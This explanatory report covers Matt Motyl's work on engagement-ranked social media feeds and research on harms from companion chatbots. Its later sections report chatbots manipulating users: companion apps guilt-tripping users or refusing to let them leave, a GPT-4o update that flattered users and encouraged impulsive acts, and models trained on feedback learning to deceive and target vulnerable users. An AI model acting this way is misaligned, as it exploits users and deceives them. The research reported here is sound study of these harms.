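# Matt Motyl on harms from engagement-optimized AI companion chatbots

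## Motyl's work on social media feeds, up to early 2025

Matt Motyl is a social psychologist who researched harmful content at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He now advises a center at the University of Southern California (USC), the Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making. The center surveys people about their experiences with technology and publishes design codes, which are rules for how a product is built rather than for what people may say on it. Its work began with social media and now also covers companion chatbots, AI products that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant.

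Social media companies optimize their feeds for engagement, which means they choose content that they predict will increase measurable use of the product, such as clicks, replies, return visits and time spent. People then see more of what holds their attention, including things they regret or think harmful. One argument is that similar harms will follow if companies optimize chatbots for the same measures.

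Only part of this case is Motyl's own. He has written about feeds and what their users report, but he does not appear to have published a solo essay on companion apps. The survey of chatbot users is a Neely Center project, and the Center presents the design code for chatbots as its own work with technologists and companies in its *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*. Much of the public argument for design rules comes from two of his colleagues, the Center's managing director Ravi Iyer and its director Nathanael Fast. Iyer also worked at Meta on similar problems, so it is easy to attribute one man's words to the other.

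Motyl holds a doctorate from the University of Virginia. He was a senior staff researcher on Meta's Civic Integrity team before the 2020 US presidential election and later worked in its Social Responsibility unit, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile *Matt Motyl*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Matt Motyl*, his work there covered election interference, misinformation, polarization and incitement to violence. These problems all depend partly on which posts a feed puts first. After Meta he became a fellow of the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who have worked on platform safety.

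### How a feed ranks by engagement

A feed has far more posts to offer than anyone will read, so software has to put them in order. Tom Cunningham, who worked at Twitter until 2022 and is also an Integrity Institute fellow, describes the usual method in *Ranking by Engagement*: platforms rank content mainly by the predicted probability that a user will engage with it. For each candidate post, a statistical model estimates how likely this user is to click, to comment, to reshare and so on. The company gives each action a weight according to how much it values that action. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by the total:

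score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that the user takes the first action on the post, w₁ is the weight of that action, and so on through all n actions.

In a hypothetical example, Post A is an angry rumor that a local school will close, and Post B gives the new opening hours of a local clinic.

| Action | Weight | Probability, post A (rumor) | Probability, post B (clinic) |
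|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Reshare | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **1.90** | **0.65** |

Slightly more people would click on the clinic post, but the rumor scores almost three times as high because people argue about it and pass it on. If 20% of readers would later call the rumor worth their time, against 80% for the clinic hours, the order would stay the same because the formula doesn't include what readers think afterwards. The company could add a fourth prediction, the chance that the reader will call the post worth their time, and give it a weight of 3. The rumor would then score 2.50 and the clinic post 3.05, so the clinic post would rank first with every engagement signal still in the formula.

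In March 2024, Motyl wrote in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *What on social media is bad for the world* that misinformation and toxic content tend to draw more engagement than factual and civil posts, so engagement-based systems spread them further. *Divergent Patterns of Engagement with Partisan and Low-Quality News* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) supports a narrower version of this claim. It compared news posts on seven platforms and found that a user's lower-quality posts received more engagement on average than the same user's higher-quality ones, though higher-quality news drew far more engagement in total because there was so much more of it. The pattern also appeared where no ranking algorithm was at work, so ranking by engagement can amplify a preference that people already have.

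Companies still have a solid reason to rank by engagement. Cunningham reports that in experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, people with the ranked feeds spend more time on the platform and are substantially more likely to keep using it in the long run. This is in tension with *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners*, in which Motyl and Glenn Ellingson, another former Facebook employee, argued that pursuing short-term engagement drives users away (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024). Their best evidence is a series of experiments inside Meta, in which researchers withheld algorithmic protections against harmful content from a share of users for at least two years. Many of those users became less engaged and some quit, while users with the strongest protections engaged more over time.

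The two findings can both be true because Cunningham's experiments compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, while Meta's compared ranked feeds with and without safeguards. Motyl and Ellingson give no effect sizes, and their suggestion that Meta's reluctance to act may explain why Facebook stopped growing in the United States is a guess. But the experiments are relevant to how long a company should wait before judging a change, since a product team with a monthly target will see a safeguard that lowers clicks this month as a failure.

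### The Neely Social Media Index

Results like Meta's stay inside the companies unless someone leaks or describes them. The Neely Center set up its Social Media Index in 2023 to collect evidence from outside the companies. The index surveys the same people in each wave, using the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) gives a sample size of 1,965.

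Respondents answer four main questions about each service they use, always for the past 28 days:

- whether they saw or experienced something there that affected them negatively;
- whether they came across content they would consider bad for the world, for example because it was misleading, hateful or needlessly divisive;
- whether they had a meaningful connection with others;
- whether they learned something useful or important.

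In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, Motyl analyzed six survey waves from March 2023 to January 2025. In the latest, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users reported seeing content they considered bad for the world, the two highest rates among 16 services. 50.9% of YouTube users had learned something useful, and most users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging reported a meaningful connection. Large public feeds generally produced more bad experiences than services for direct communication. This pattern fits the criticism of ranking but falls well short of proving it, because a video call differs from a feed in many other ways.

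Motyl found no significant change over the two years in any platform's rate of "bad for the world" reports. An earlier post in the series, the Psychology of Technology Institute's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, reported that the share of US adults who said they had personally negative experiences fell in the first year from one in three to 26.75%. The rate fell 37% on Nextdoor and 21% on Facebook but did not change significantly on Instagram. The post links part of the decline to some companies' decision to show less political content. The survey cannot confirm this, because the later wave was also conducted in a quieter period before the 2024 election campaign.

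Surveys can capture what platforms' logs of every tap leave out. In the worked example, the log records that a person commented on the rumor, but not that the person wished it had never appeared. Surveys can also pick up harms that automated systems miss, a point that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, made to the US Senate and that the Institute takes up. They also make it possible to compare companies, because researchers can ask the same panel the same question about every service, whereas one company's internal measures cannot be compared with a rival's. Motyl describes the aim as independent, verifiable measurement across platforms.

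Self-reports have their own weaknesses. People may start answering "no" once they learn that "yes" brings follow-up questions. Motyl thought this was unlikely to explain the decline in reports, because the decline occurred mostly on a couple of platforms that had changed their products, and people who reported a bad experience in one wave tended to report one again in the next. A harder problem is that a bad experience may not reflect bad design. Nextdoor users had some of the highest rates of negative experience in 2023, but their written answers showed that many had simply read about crimes near their homes, which is unpleasant but useful to know. A reported bad experience is therefore a reason to look closer, and the written answers are needed to tell whether the design is at fault.

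### The design code and *Better Feeds*

Later in 2023 the Neely Center published its Design Code for Social Media, which makes nine recommendations. The code is the Center's, and Iyer has been its main advocate. In broad terms, USC Marshall's *Neely Center Continues Its Leading Ethical Voice* explains, the nine give users more control over content, protect children through better defaults, improve the incentives of publishers and make platforms harder to manipulate. Iyer went through the main ones in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *A Design Code for Big Tech*. A Minnesota bill of February 2024, HF 4400, turned several of them into legal language, and *Preventing Unwanted Experiences*, a set of slides in support of the bill, shows how specific they can get:

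- **Quality over engagement.** Platforms should rank by what users judge to be good, especially in important conversations. The bill would have feeds follow what users ask to see and what they perceive as high quality.
- **Stated wishes first.** Users should be able to say what they do and do not want, and the platform should comply even where their clicks point the other way.
- **Rate limits.** Small groups should not be able to dominate a space. Under the bill, new accounts could not comment, invite or message more than the median user does, and established accounts would lose reach once their activity passed two standard deviations from the median.
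- **Privacy by default.** A protective default is a safer setting that applies unless the user changes it. In the bill, accounts start out hidden from the public and strangers cannot open a conversation.
- **Protection for children through the device.** A parent marks a phone as a child's, and apps on it adjust without checking anyone's age. On such phones the bill rules out endless feeds, autoplay and feeds tuned for time spent, beyond what the user has expressly chosen.
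- **Open experiments.** Companies should publish what they learn when they test versions of a product.

Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to disclose how much time people spend on them, how their algorithms prioritize posts, and the results of their user experiments, according to the Psychology of Technology Institute.

The Center prefers rules of this kind to content moderation, the removal or demotion of individual posts, for reasons of scale and power. In USC Marshall's *What If AI Came With a Nutrition Label*, Fast says it is nearly impossible to keep up with hate speech because an estimated five billion users keep changing how they talk. The article also warns that a company or government that defines harmful content could abuse that power. Iyer adds that moderators catch only what they can define, so a platform that demotes hate speech will still carry "fear speech",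 which stirs up hatred without using any forbidden words. Neither man wants to abolish moderation, and in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*, Fast (2025) calls some degree of it warranted.

The Neely Center describes the code in its launch post as "content agnostic", a minimum that people of different politics could sign and that companies might adopt voluntarily or legislators might require. This leaves users to judge content, but somebody has to collect and interpret their ratings, and Iyer concedes that there is no established best practice for measuring what users see as quality. Two companies could therefore both comply and end up with quite different feeds.

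Motyl and Iyer co-wrote *Better Feeds*, a later and more technical set of proposals, with fourteen others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, released it in March 2025. *Better Feeds* argues that platforms have alternatives to today's feeds besides chronological ones. Feeds can stay personalized and use some engagement data, it says, if platforms aim at what users value over the long term. To find that out, platforms need surveys and stated preferences as well as clicks.

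They ask platforms to publish the input data and weights in their ranking formulas (the w's in the equation above) and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. Users should be able to choose easily among ranking systems, including at least one built for long-term value, and platforms should honor what users say they want to see or block. For minors, the default should be a system built for long-term value. If a company knows too little about what serves minors, it should use a feed without personalization.

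The most demanding request is that platforms continuously run holdout experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. Platforms would also have to publish the aggregate results and submit to an independent audit. Meta's own two-year experiments, as Motyl and Ellingson describe them, used a similar method, but under this proposal the public would see the results.

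### The dispute over evidence of harm

All these proposals assume that feeds do enough damage to justify rules, and researchers disagree about that. The Psychology of Technology Institute itself describes the claim that teenage girls face special risk on some platforms as disputed. Motyl also studied polarization at Meta. According to the Integrity Institute's *Resident Fellow* profile of Cunningham, he used the large Facebook and Instagram studies of the 2020 election and concluded that social media has probably not contributed hugely to polarization in the United States.

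When Hendrix raised the objection about young people's mental health, Iyer replied that the average effect is the wrong thing to look at. He recalled a figure from Meta's leaked internal research: among teenagers with body image issues, about 30% said Instagram harmed them and about 35% said it helped. The average effect might be zero or slightly positive, but that would not help the 30%. In his view, a company should reverse a design decision that leads to more bullying or keeps children up at night, even if no one has shown that social media caused a mental health crisis. Motyl's surveys supply the kind of evidence Iyer's argument requires, since they count people who report bad experiences and do not try to estimate an overall effect on well-being.

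The reply is persuasive for rules that take little away from users. Hardly anyone benefits when strangers message children, so blocking those messages by default doesn't require proof about national rates of depression. The reply is weaker where the same feature helps one person and hurts another, because a rule that protects the 30% could take something from the 35%. A survey can show that people have bad experiences on a platform, but not whether a particular change would reduce them or what else users would lose. The holdout experiments in *Better Feeds* are better suited to answering those questions.

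By early 2025, social media feeds and chatbots had begun to overlap. In his two-year review of the index, Motyl wrote that Meta had created accounts run by AI agents, which joined conversations on Facebook, gave advice and offered to sell "gently used" goods they did not have. That April, Fast announced that the Center and its partners were working on a design code for "social AI".

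## Early surveys of chatbot users, 2023 to 2025

The Neely Center began asking Americans about chatbots in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Motyl described the results in *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences*, a post he wrote with Nathanael Fast and Jimmy Narang, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center. The newsletter Designing Tomorrow lists the post under all three names on its page *USC Marshall Neely Ethics & Technology Indices*, with the date January 11, 2024. The post appears to be the fullest statement about chatbots that carries Motyl's name.

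### The Neely-UAS Artificial Intelligence Index

The survey is named after the Understanding America Study, the panel that also answers the Center's questions about social media. The first wave had 1,965 respondents, all US adults, and the second, in September and October 2023, had 9,936. Motyl, Narang and Fast date the first wave to March 2023 in one sentence and to May in another. Both dates are probably right, because the Center's first social media survey also had 1,965 respondents and ran from March 2 to May 7, according to USC Marshall's *Neely Center Introduces First-of-its-Kind Social Media Index*. The Neely Center's page for the AI index calls the autumn survey the first wave, presumably because the longer questionnaire started then.

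In the spring, just over 10% of adults had used a text chatbot. By October the share was 18%, which the post describes as an 80% increase in five months. Chance cannot explain the rise, since the margin of error, before any adjustment for weighting, is about 1.3 percentage points for the first figure and under one point for the second. The three researchers also point out that the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, had found 18%. Pew's figure, from July 2023, was for ChatGPT alone, as the trade publication HR Dive reports, while the Neely question covered all text chatbots, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

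These early adopters were more likely than other adults to be men, young, Asian, well educated and well off. Republicans were 35–37% less likely than everyone else to have heard of chatbots and used them. Half of the users went back regularly, 22% at least once a week and 28% once or a few times a month.

Pew had asked ChatGPT users about three purposes: entertainment, learning and work. The Neely survey offered a longer list of reasons that included company, and respondents could choose more than one. The last column below multiplies each share by the 18% of adults who had used a chatbot.

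| Reason for using a chatbot, autumn 2023 | Share of users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 66% | 11.9% |
| Work | 36.8% | 6.6% |
| Entertainment | 35.4% | 6.4% |
| Learning something new | 27.3% | 4.9% |
| Improving their communications | 26% | 4.7% |
| Social connection | 5% | 0.9% |
| Mental health assistance | 4% | 0.7% |
| Extra income | 3.3% | 0.6% |

Few respondents gave social connection as a reason for using chatbots, but 0.9% of US adults is still more than two million people. The second wave was just large enough to detect this group, since roughly 90 of its approximately 1,800 chatbot users chose social connection. The first wave had only about 200 users, so the same share would have been ten people.

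Of the users surveyed, 83% found the tools at least somewhat useful, including 40% who found them very or extremely useful. In their written answers, users mentioned drafting emails and lesson plans, summarizing long texts and writing code. They complained that the tools' responses were unreliable, missed what the person wanted or sounded too much like a bot.

Of the users surveyed, 51% called the applications at least somewhat harmful, and 49% called them not very or not at all harmful. Only 11% chose "very" or "extremely" harmful, so most of the 51% chose "somewhat". The main harms they described in writing were companies replacing workers, students cheating on assignments, and people passing on false information without checking it, rather than dependence or companionship.

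Motyl, Narang and Fast called these worries reasonable because models learn from human writing and can reproduce discriminatory or upsetting norms. As one remedy they suggested constitutional AI, the method Anthropic used for its chatbot Claude, in which developers define the values they want and then train the model toward them. They wrote that chatbots give "an alarmingly realistic sense of communicating with another person", but they said this to explain why the products had spread so fast. They did not discuss dependence or engagement optimization. Their summary also overstates the concern about harm by attributing it to about half of all US adults, when the 51% was a share of users.

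### What the survey could detect

The Social Media Index asks about people's own experiences, but the AI survey asked for an opinion about the technology: "How harmful do you find AI applications such as ChatGPT, Bard, or Bing Chat?" Someone could answer "very harmful" because they expected layoffs, even if they had never had a bad experience, and someone with a troubling habit could answer "not at all". The 51% therefore cannot be compared with the 27.7% who, in the Neely Center's first social media survey, reported seeing content on Facebook that they considered bad for the world. The question also named only general-purpose products, so someone who used only a dedicated companion app might not have counted as a user.

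Open-ended answers are also limited because people write down what is already on their minds. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center later asked people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, about specific harms. *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* reports that 63% thought the spread of these models was likely to cause social isolation by replacing human communication, slightly more than the 59% who expected a significant loss of jobs. The two surveys were more than a year apart, and respondents to the later one were predicting effects on society, not reporting their own loneliness. Still, the contrast makes it hard to read much into the absence of isolation from the 2023 list.

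A survey of this size would miss severe but rare harm even with perfect questions. Suppose chatbots seriously harmed one user in 1,000. A sample of 1,800 users would include about two such people on average, and there would be roughly a one-in-six chance that it included none. If nobody in the sample reported a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 600, based on a common rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at three divided by the sample size. At the level of use in late 2023, one in 600 would have been more than 75,000 adults. The people with the worst outcomes are also among the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

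People also cannot report a harm they have not noticed. A man who sees his friends less because a chatbot is easier company may well rate it extremely useful, and flattery works best on users who mistake it for good judgment. Detecting either harm requires comparing users with similar people who used the chatbot less or differently, which the later experiments on dependence were designed to do. Some people who do notice a harm may not want to tell a pollster that they talk to a chatbot because they are lonely.

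Usage records avoid part of this problem. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while self-expression was a relatively small share. This fits the low figure for social connection in 2023. But these figures are shares of conversations rather than people, so a small group of users who rely heavily on ChatGPT for comfort would barely affect the total.

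The 2024 post predicted that curiosity would give way to other reasons for using chatbots as users learned what the tools could do. Another survey of the same panel could have tested that prediction and shown how many people who used chatbots out of curiosity in 2023 later turned to them for company.

### Later work by Motyl and the Center

The Neely Center does not appear to have published another wave of the AI index, and Motyl does not appear to have published or said anything mainly about chatbots or companion apps since January 2024. His most closely related later work is about connections between people. In February 2024 he and Juliana Schroeder examined loneliness among users of different social media platforms. In July he asked whether people still had meaningful connections online after a year marked by "an influx of AI chatbots", according to the subtitle that Designing Tomorrow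 lists.

The Neely Center's *Advancing technological intelligence to improve the human-technology relationship* reports that the overall rate of meaningful connection had held steady for 15 months, but that less educated people had become less likely to report such connections (down 12.1%) and more educated people more likely (up 4.4%). This widening gap might leave some people more open to an artificial friend, but the survey covered social platforms and cannot show whether chatbots played any part.

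The Center's warnings about companions have come from Motyl's colleagues. Fast and Ravi Iyer wrote *Designing AI to Help Children Flourish* with Ron Ivey and Jonathan Teubner, a 2025 paper on the risks of AI companions for young people, including over-dependence and loss of privacy, as Fast reported that September. In January 2026 the Neely Center (2026) announced a five-year, $4 million initiative with the Knight Foundation and USC's Marshall School of Business, led by Fast and Iyer. One of its four areas, "AI and social media indices", may produce more survey data.

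### Adult and teenage use by 2026

In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew in February and found that about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact share of users as 49%, up from 33% in 2024. One in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship.

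That tenth of adults compares with the 0.7% who in 2023 had gone to a chatbot for mental health assistance. Wording explains some of the gap, because emotional support can mean a chat after a bad day, and few people would call that mental health assistance, but it is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference. Most of the growth must come from wider use and from users bringing more personal matters to the same products. Adults most often told Pew that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness and relationships, but these answers miss the same things as the Neely ratings.

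Comparisons between pollsters are less reliable. The table adds four results to those above. Consumer Reports asked Americans about health-related use, and Rainie's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) gave the Elon survey's figure for adults. The 72% for teenagers comes from a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that rates and campaigns on children's media, reported in its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The 64% is a Pew figure cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

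| Source | Date | Group | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motyl, Narang and Fast | Autumn 2023 | Adults | Has used a text chatbot | 18% |
| Consumer Reports | November 2023 | Americans | Used a chatbot for a health matter in the past six months | 21% |
| Rainie | Published March 2025 | Adults | Uses a large language model | 52% |
| Common Sense Media | Published July 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Has used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
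| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Adults | Uses chatbots | 49% |
| Virginia Division of Legislative Services | 2026 | Teenagers | Uses chatbots | 64% |

Taken literally, some of these figures contradict each other. More people had reportedly discussed their health with a chatbot by November 2023 than had ever used one a month earlier. Rainie's figure for adults is higher than the one Pew found a year later. Part of the rise from 33% to 49% in Pew's own surveys may reflect new wording, because before 2026 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and asked only people who had heard at least a little about them.

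The figures for teenagers look even stranger, because more of them had used companions than had used chatbots at all, although companions are a kind of chatbot. One reason may be that Common Sense Media counted anyone who had tried a companion even once. Another may be that the term is broad. Torney (2025), who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, told the US Senate that AI companions include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them for mental health or emotional support. If the teenagers understood the term that way, the 72% would include many who had never opened a dedicated companion app.

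The same survey's narrower results are more informative. Over half of the teenagers used companions at least a few times a month, and about one in three had used them for social interaction and relationships, including friendship, romance, role-play and practicing conversation. A similar share found talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to real-life friends. Common Sense Media supports a legal ban on companions for minors and stresses the risks, but it also reports that 80% of teenagers put real friendships first and that half distrust the advice AI gives them. Its survey included a question about users' experiences, which the Neely AI survey lacked, and about one in three teenage companion users said that something a companion said or did had made them uncomfortable.

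## Evidence on time spent, dependence, flattery and young users, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot has no stock of posts to rank, so optimizing it for engagement has to work differently than optimizing a feed. Research on the methods and their effects comes from universities, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, not from Motyl or the Neely Center. It supports the comparison with social media better for some harms than for others.

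### How engagement enters a chatbot

One route is training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and adjust it so that highly rated responses become more likely. The rating is a weighted combination of signals, including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Social media feeds use a similar weighted score, with clicks as a signal where this training uses thumbs-up ratings.

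Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell an invention. A frank reply scores 0.9 for quality, and half of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores only 0.6 for quality, but 90% of users would like it. The total is the quality score plus the thumbs-up rate multiplied by its weight:

| Weight on thumbs-up | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
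| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

Changing the weight given to user ratings in training changes the model, which may flatter even people who have never rated a reply, whereas changing a weight in a feed's ranking only reorders the same posts.

Engagement can also shape a chatbot when a company chooses between versions of it. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage patterns. A company that keeps whichever version brings more people back is selecting for engagement, even if it didn't use engagement as a signal in training.

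Some product features give people a reason to continue or return, such as memory of past chats, a question at the end of each answer and unprompted messages. These features also have ordinary uses, and their effects are not always large. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week British trial in which giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

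Chatbots differ from social media mainly in who writes the material. A feed can show an angry rumor only if somebody has posted one, but a chatbot writes each reply for one person, so training can push its replies toward whatever users reward. The exchange is also private, so no other reader can object to it. Cathy Fang, an MIT researcher who studies chatbot use, points out in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) that people who game or use social media are still dealing with other people, while a chatbot user is alone with the bot. However, a company can replace a faulty model within days, whereas it can't rewrite its users' posts.

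Companies reply that their business rewards usefulness. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It argued that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

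This has some merit, because an advertising business can earn more from every extra minute, while a subscriber who pays a flat fee and chats all night mostly uses up the company's computing power. But OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is a measure of engagement. People may return to a product and renew their subscription because it is useful or because using it has become a habit they regret.

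### Time spent and the goodbye study

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave a chat. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of chats, and more often in longer ones.

They then audited six of the most popular companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app and then saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each was manipulative. They counted a reply as manipulative if it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or refused to let the user go.

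Manipulative replies made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The subscription argument applies to only part of this market, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising.

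The audit can't show why the replies occurred, since a deliberate retention tactic, role-play and a habit acquired in training would all look the same from outside. De Freitas and colleagues regard the replies as default behavior because they appeared after only four exchanges. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, however, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a melodramatic character may cling to the user because its creator wrote it that way.

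To measure the effect, the researchers built an AI companion and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye message and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines results from both experiments.

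| Reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarize the result as up to 14 times more engagement after users said goodbye. By their averages, people who received the most effective reply stayed six times as long, wrote seven times as many words and sent almost 16 times as many messages, all from a very low base. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

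This resembles the complaint about feeds, since people become more active without enjoying themselves more. The last column also shows why competition may not solve the problem. Pleading and coercion put people off, but the hint that kept them longest did not detectably do so.

An extra minute and a half is not in itself a serious harm. But the participants had known their companion for only 15 minutes, and a guilt appeal might be much stronger in a long relationship. De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

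### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made this tendency much worse. OpenAI said the new version also reinforced users' anger and doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

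The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further training signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, much as the extra weight does in the invention example.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Motyl and Ellingson had criticized social media companies for the same reliance on short-term measures a year earlier. OpenAI reversed its mistake within days, but this flattery was blatant, and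 a milder kind might have gone unnoticed.

Half a year before the episode, Williams and Carroll (2024) had studied such training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models trained to earn positive feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average satisfaction score would barely reflect the problem. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but it did not measure how often commercial chatbots manipulate users.

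In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans to test how flattery affects people. Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views. Others used a neutral chatbot, one that challenged them, or none.

People with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This gap was narrower than in the neutral group, which accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

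In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot praised its objective advice. A company that let users vote on a chatbot's style would therefore get more flattery. Because Ibrahim and colleagues set the level of flattery themselves, their results don't show how sycophantic the chatbots on sale in 2026 are.

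### Dependence and loneliness

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of it in 2025. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with ordinary users. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend.

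The second was a randomized trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and they socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

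These associations were small. A one-unit increase in daily use was associated with loneliness higher by 0.03 (on a scale from 1 to 4), dependence higher by 0.10 (on a scale from 1 to 5), and socializing lower by 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 5). Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45, so most participants were close to the bottom of the dependence scale.

The trial also can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, and there was no group without a chatbot. The assigned conditions seem to have mattered little. The March 2025 version reported some advantages for voice over text, but the abstract on the Media Lab's page, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

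Loneliness and chatbot use could easily cause each other. A person who knows nobody in a new city may start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. If the chatbot is good company, the person has less reason to accept an awkward invitation from a colleague, makes fewer friends and has more empty evenings to fill. A survey at any one point would show only that lonely people use chatbots a lot.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn tracked more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Using a broader measure of social connection, they found evidence that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

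In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But all three measurements came from that second survey, so it is unknown which came first. Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second.

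Short experiments have found benefits. De Freitas also worked on *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which proposed that companions help because people feel heard. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being relative to students without it.

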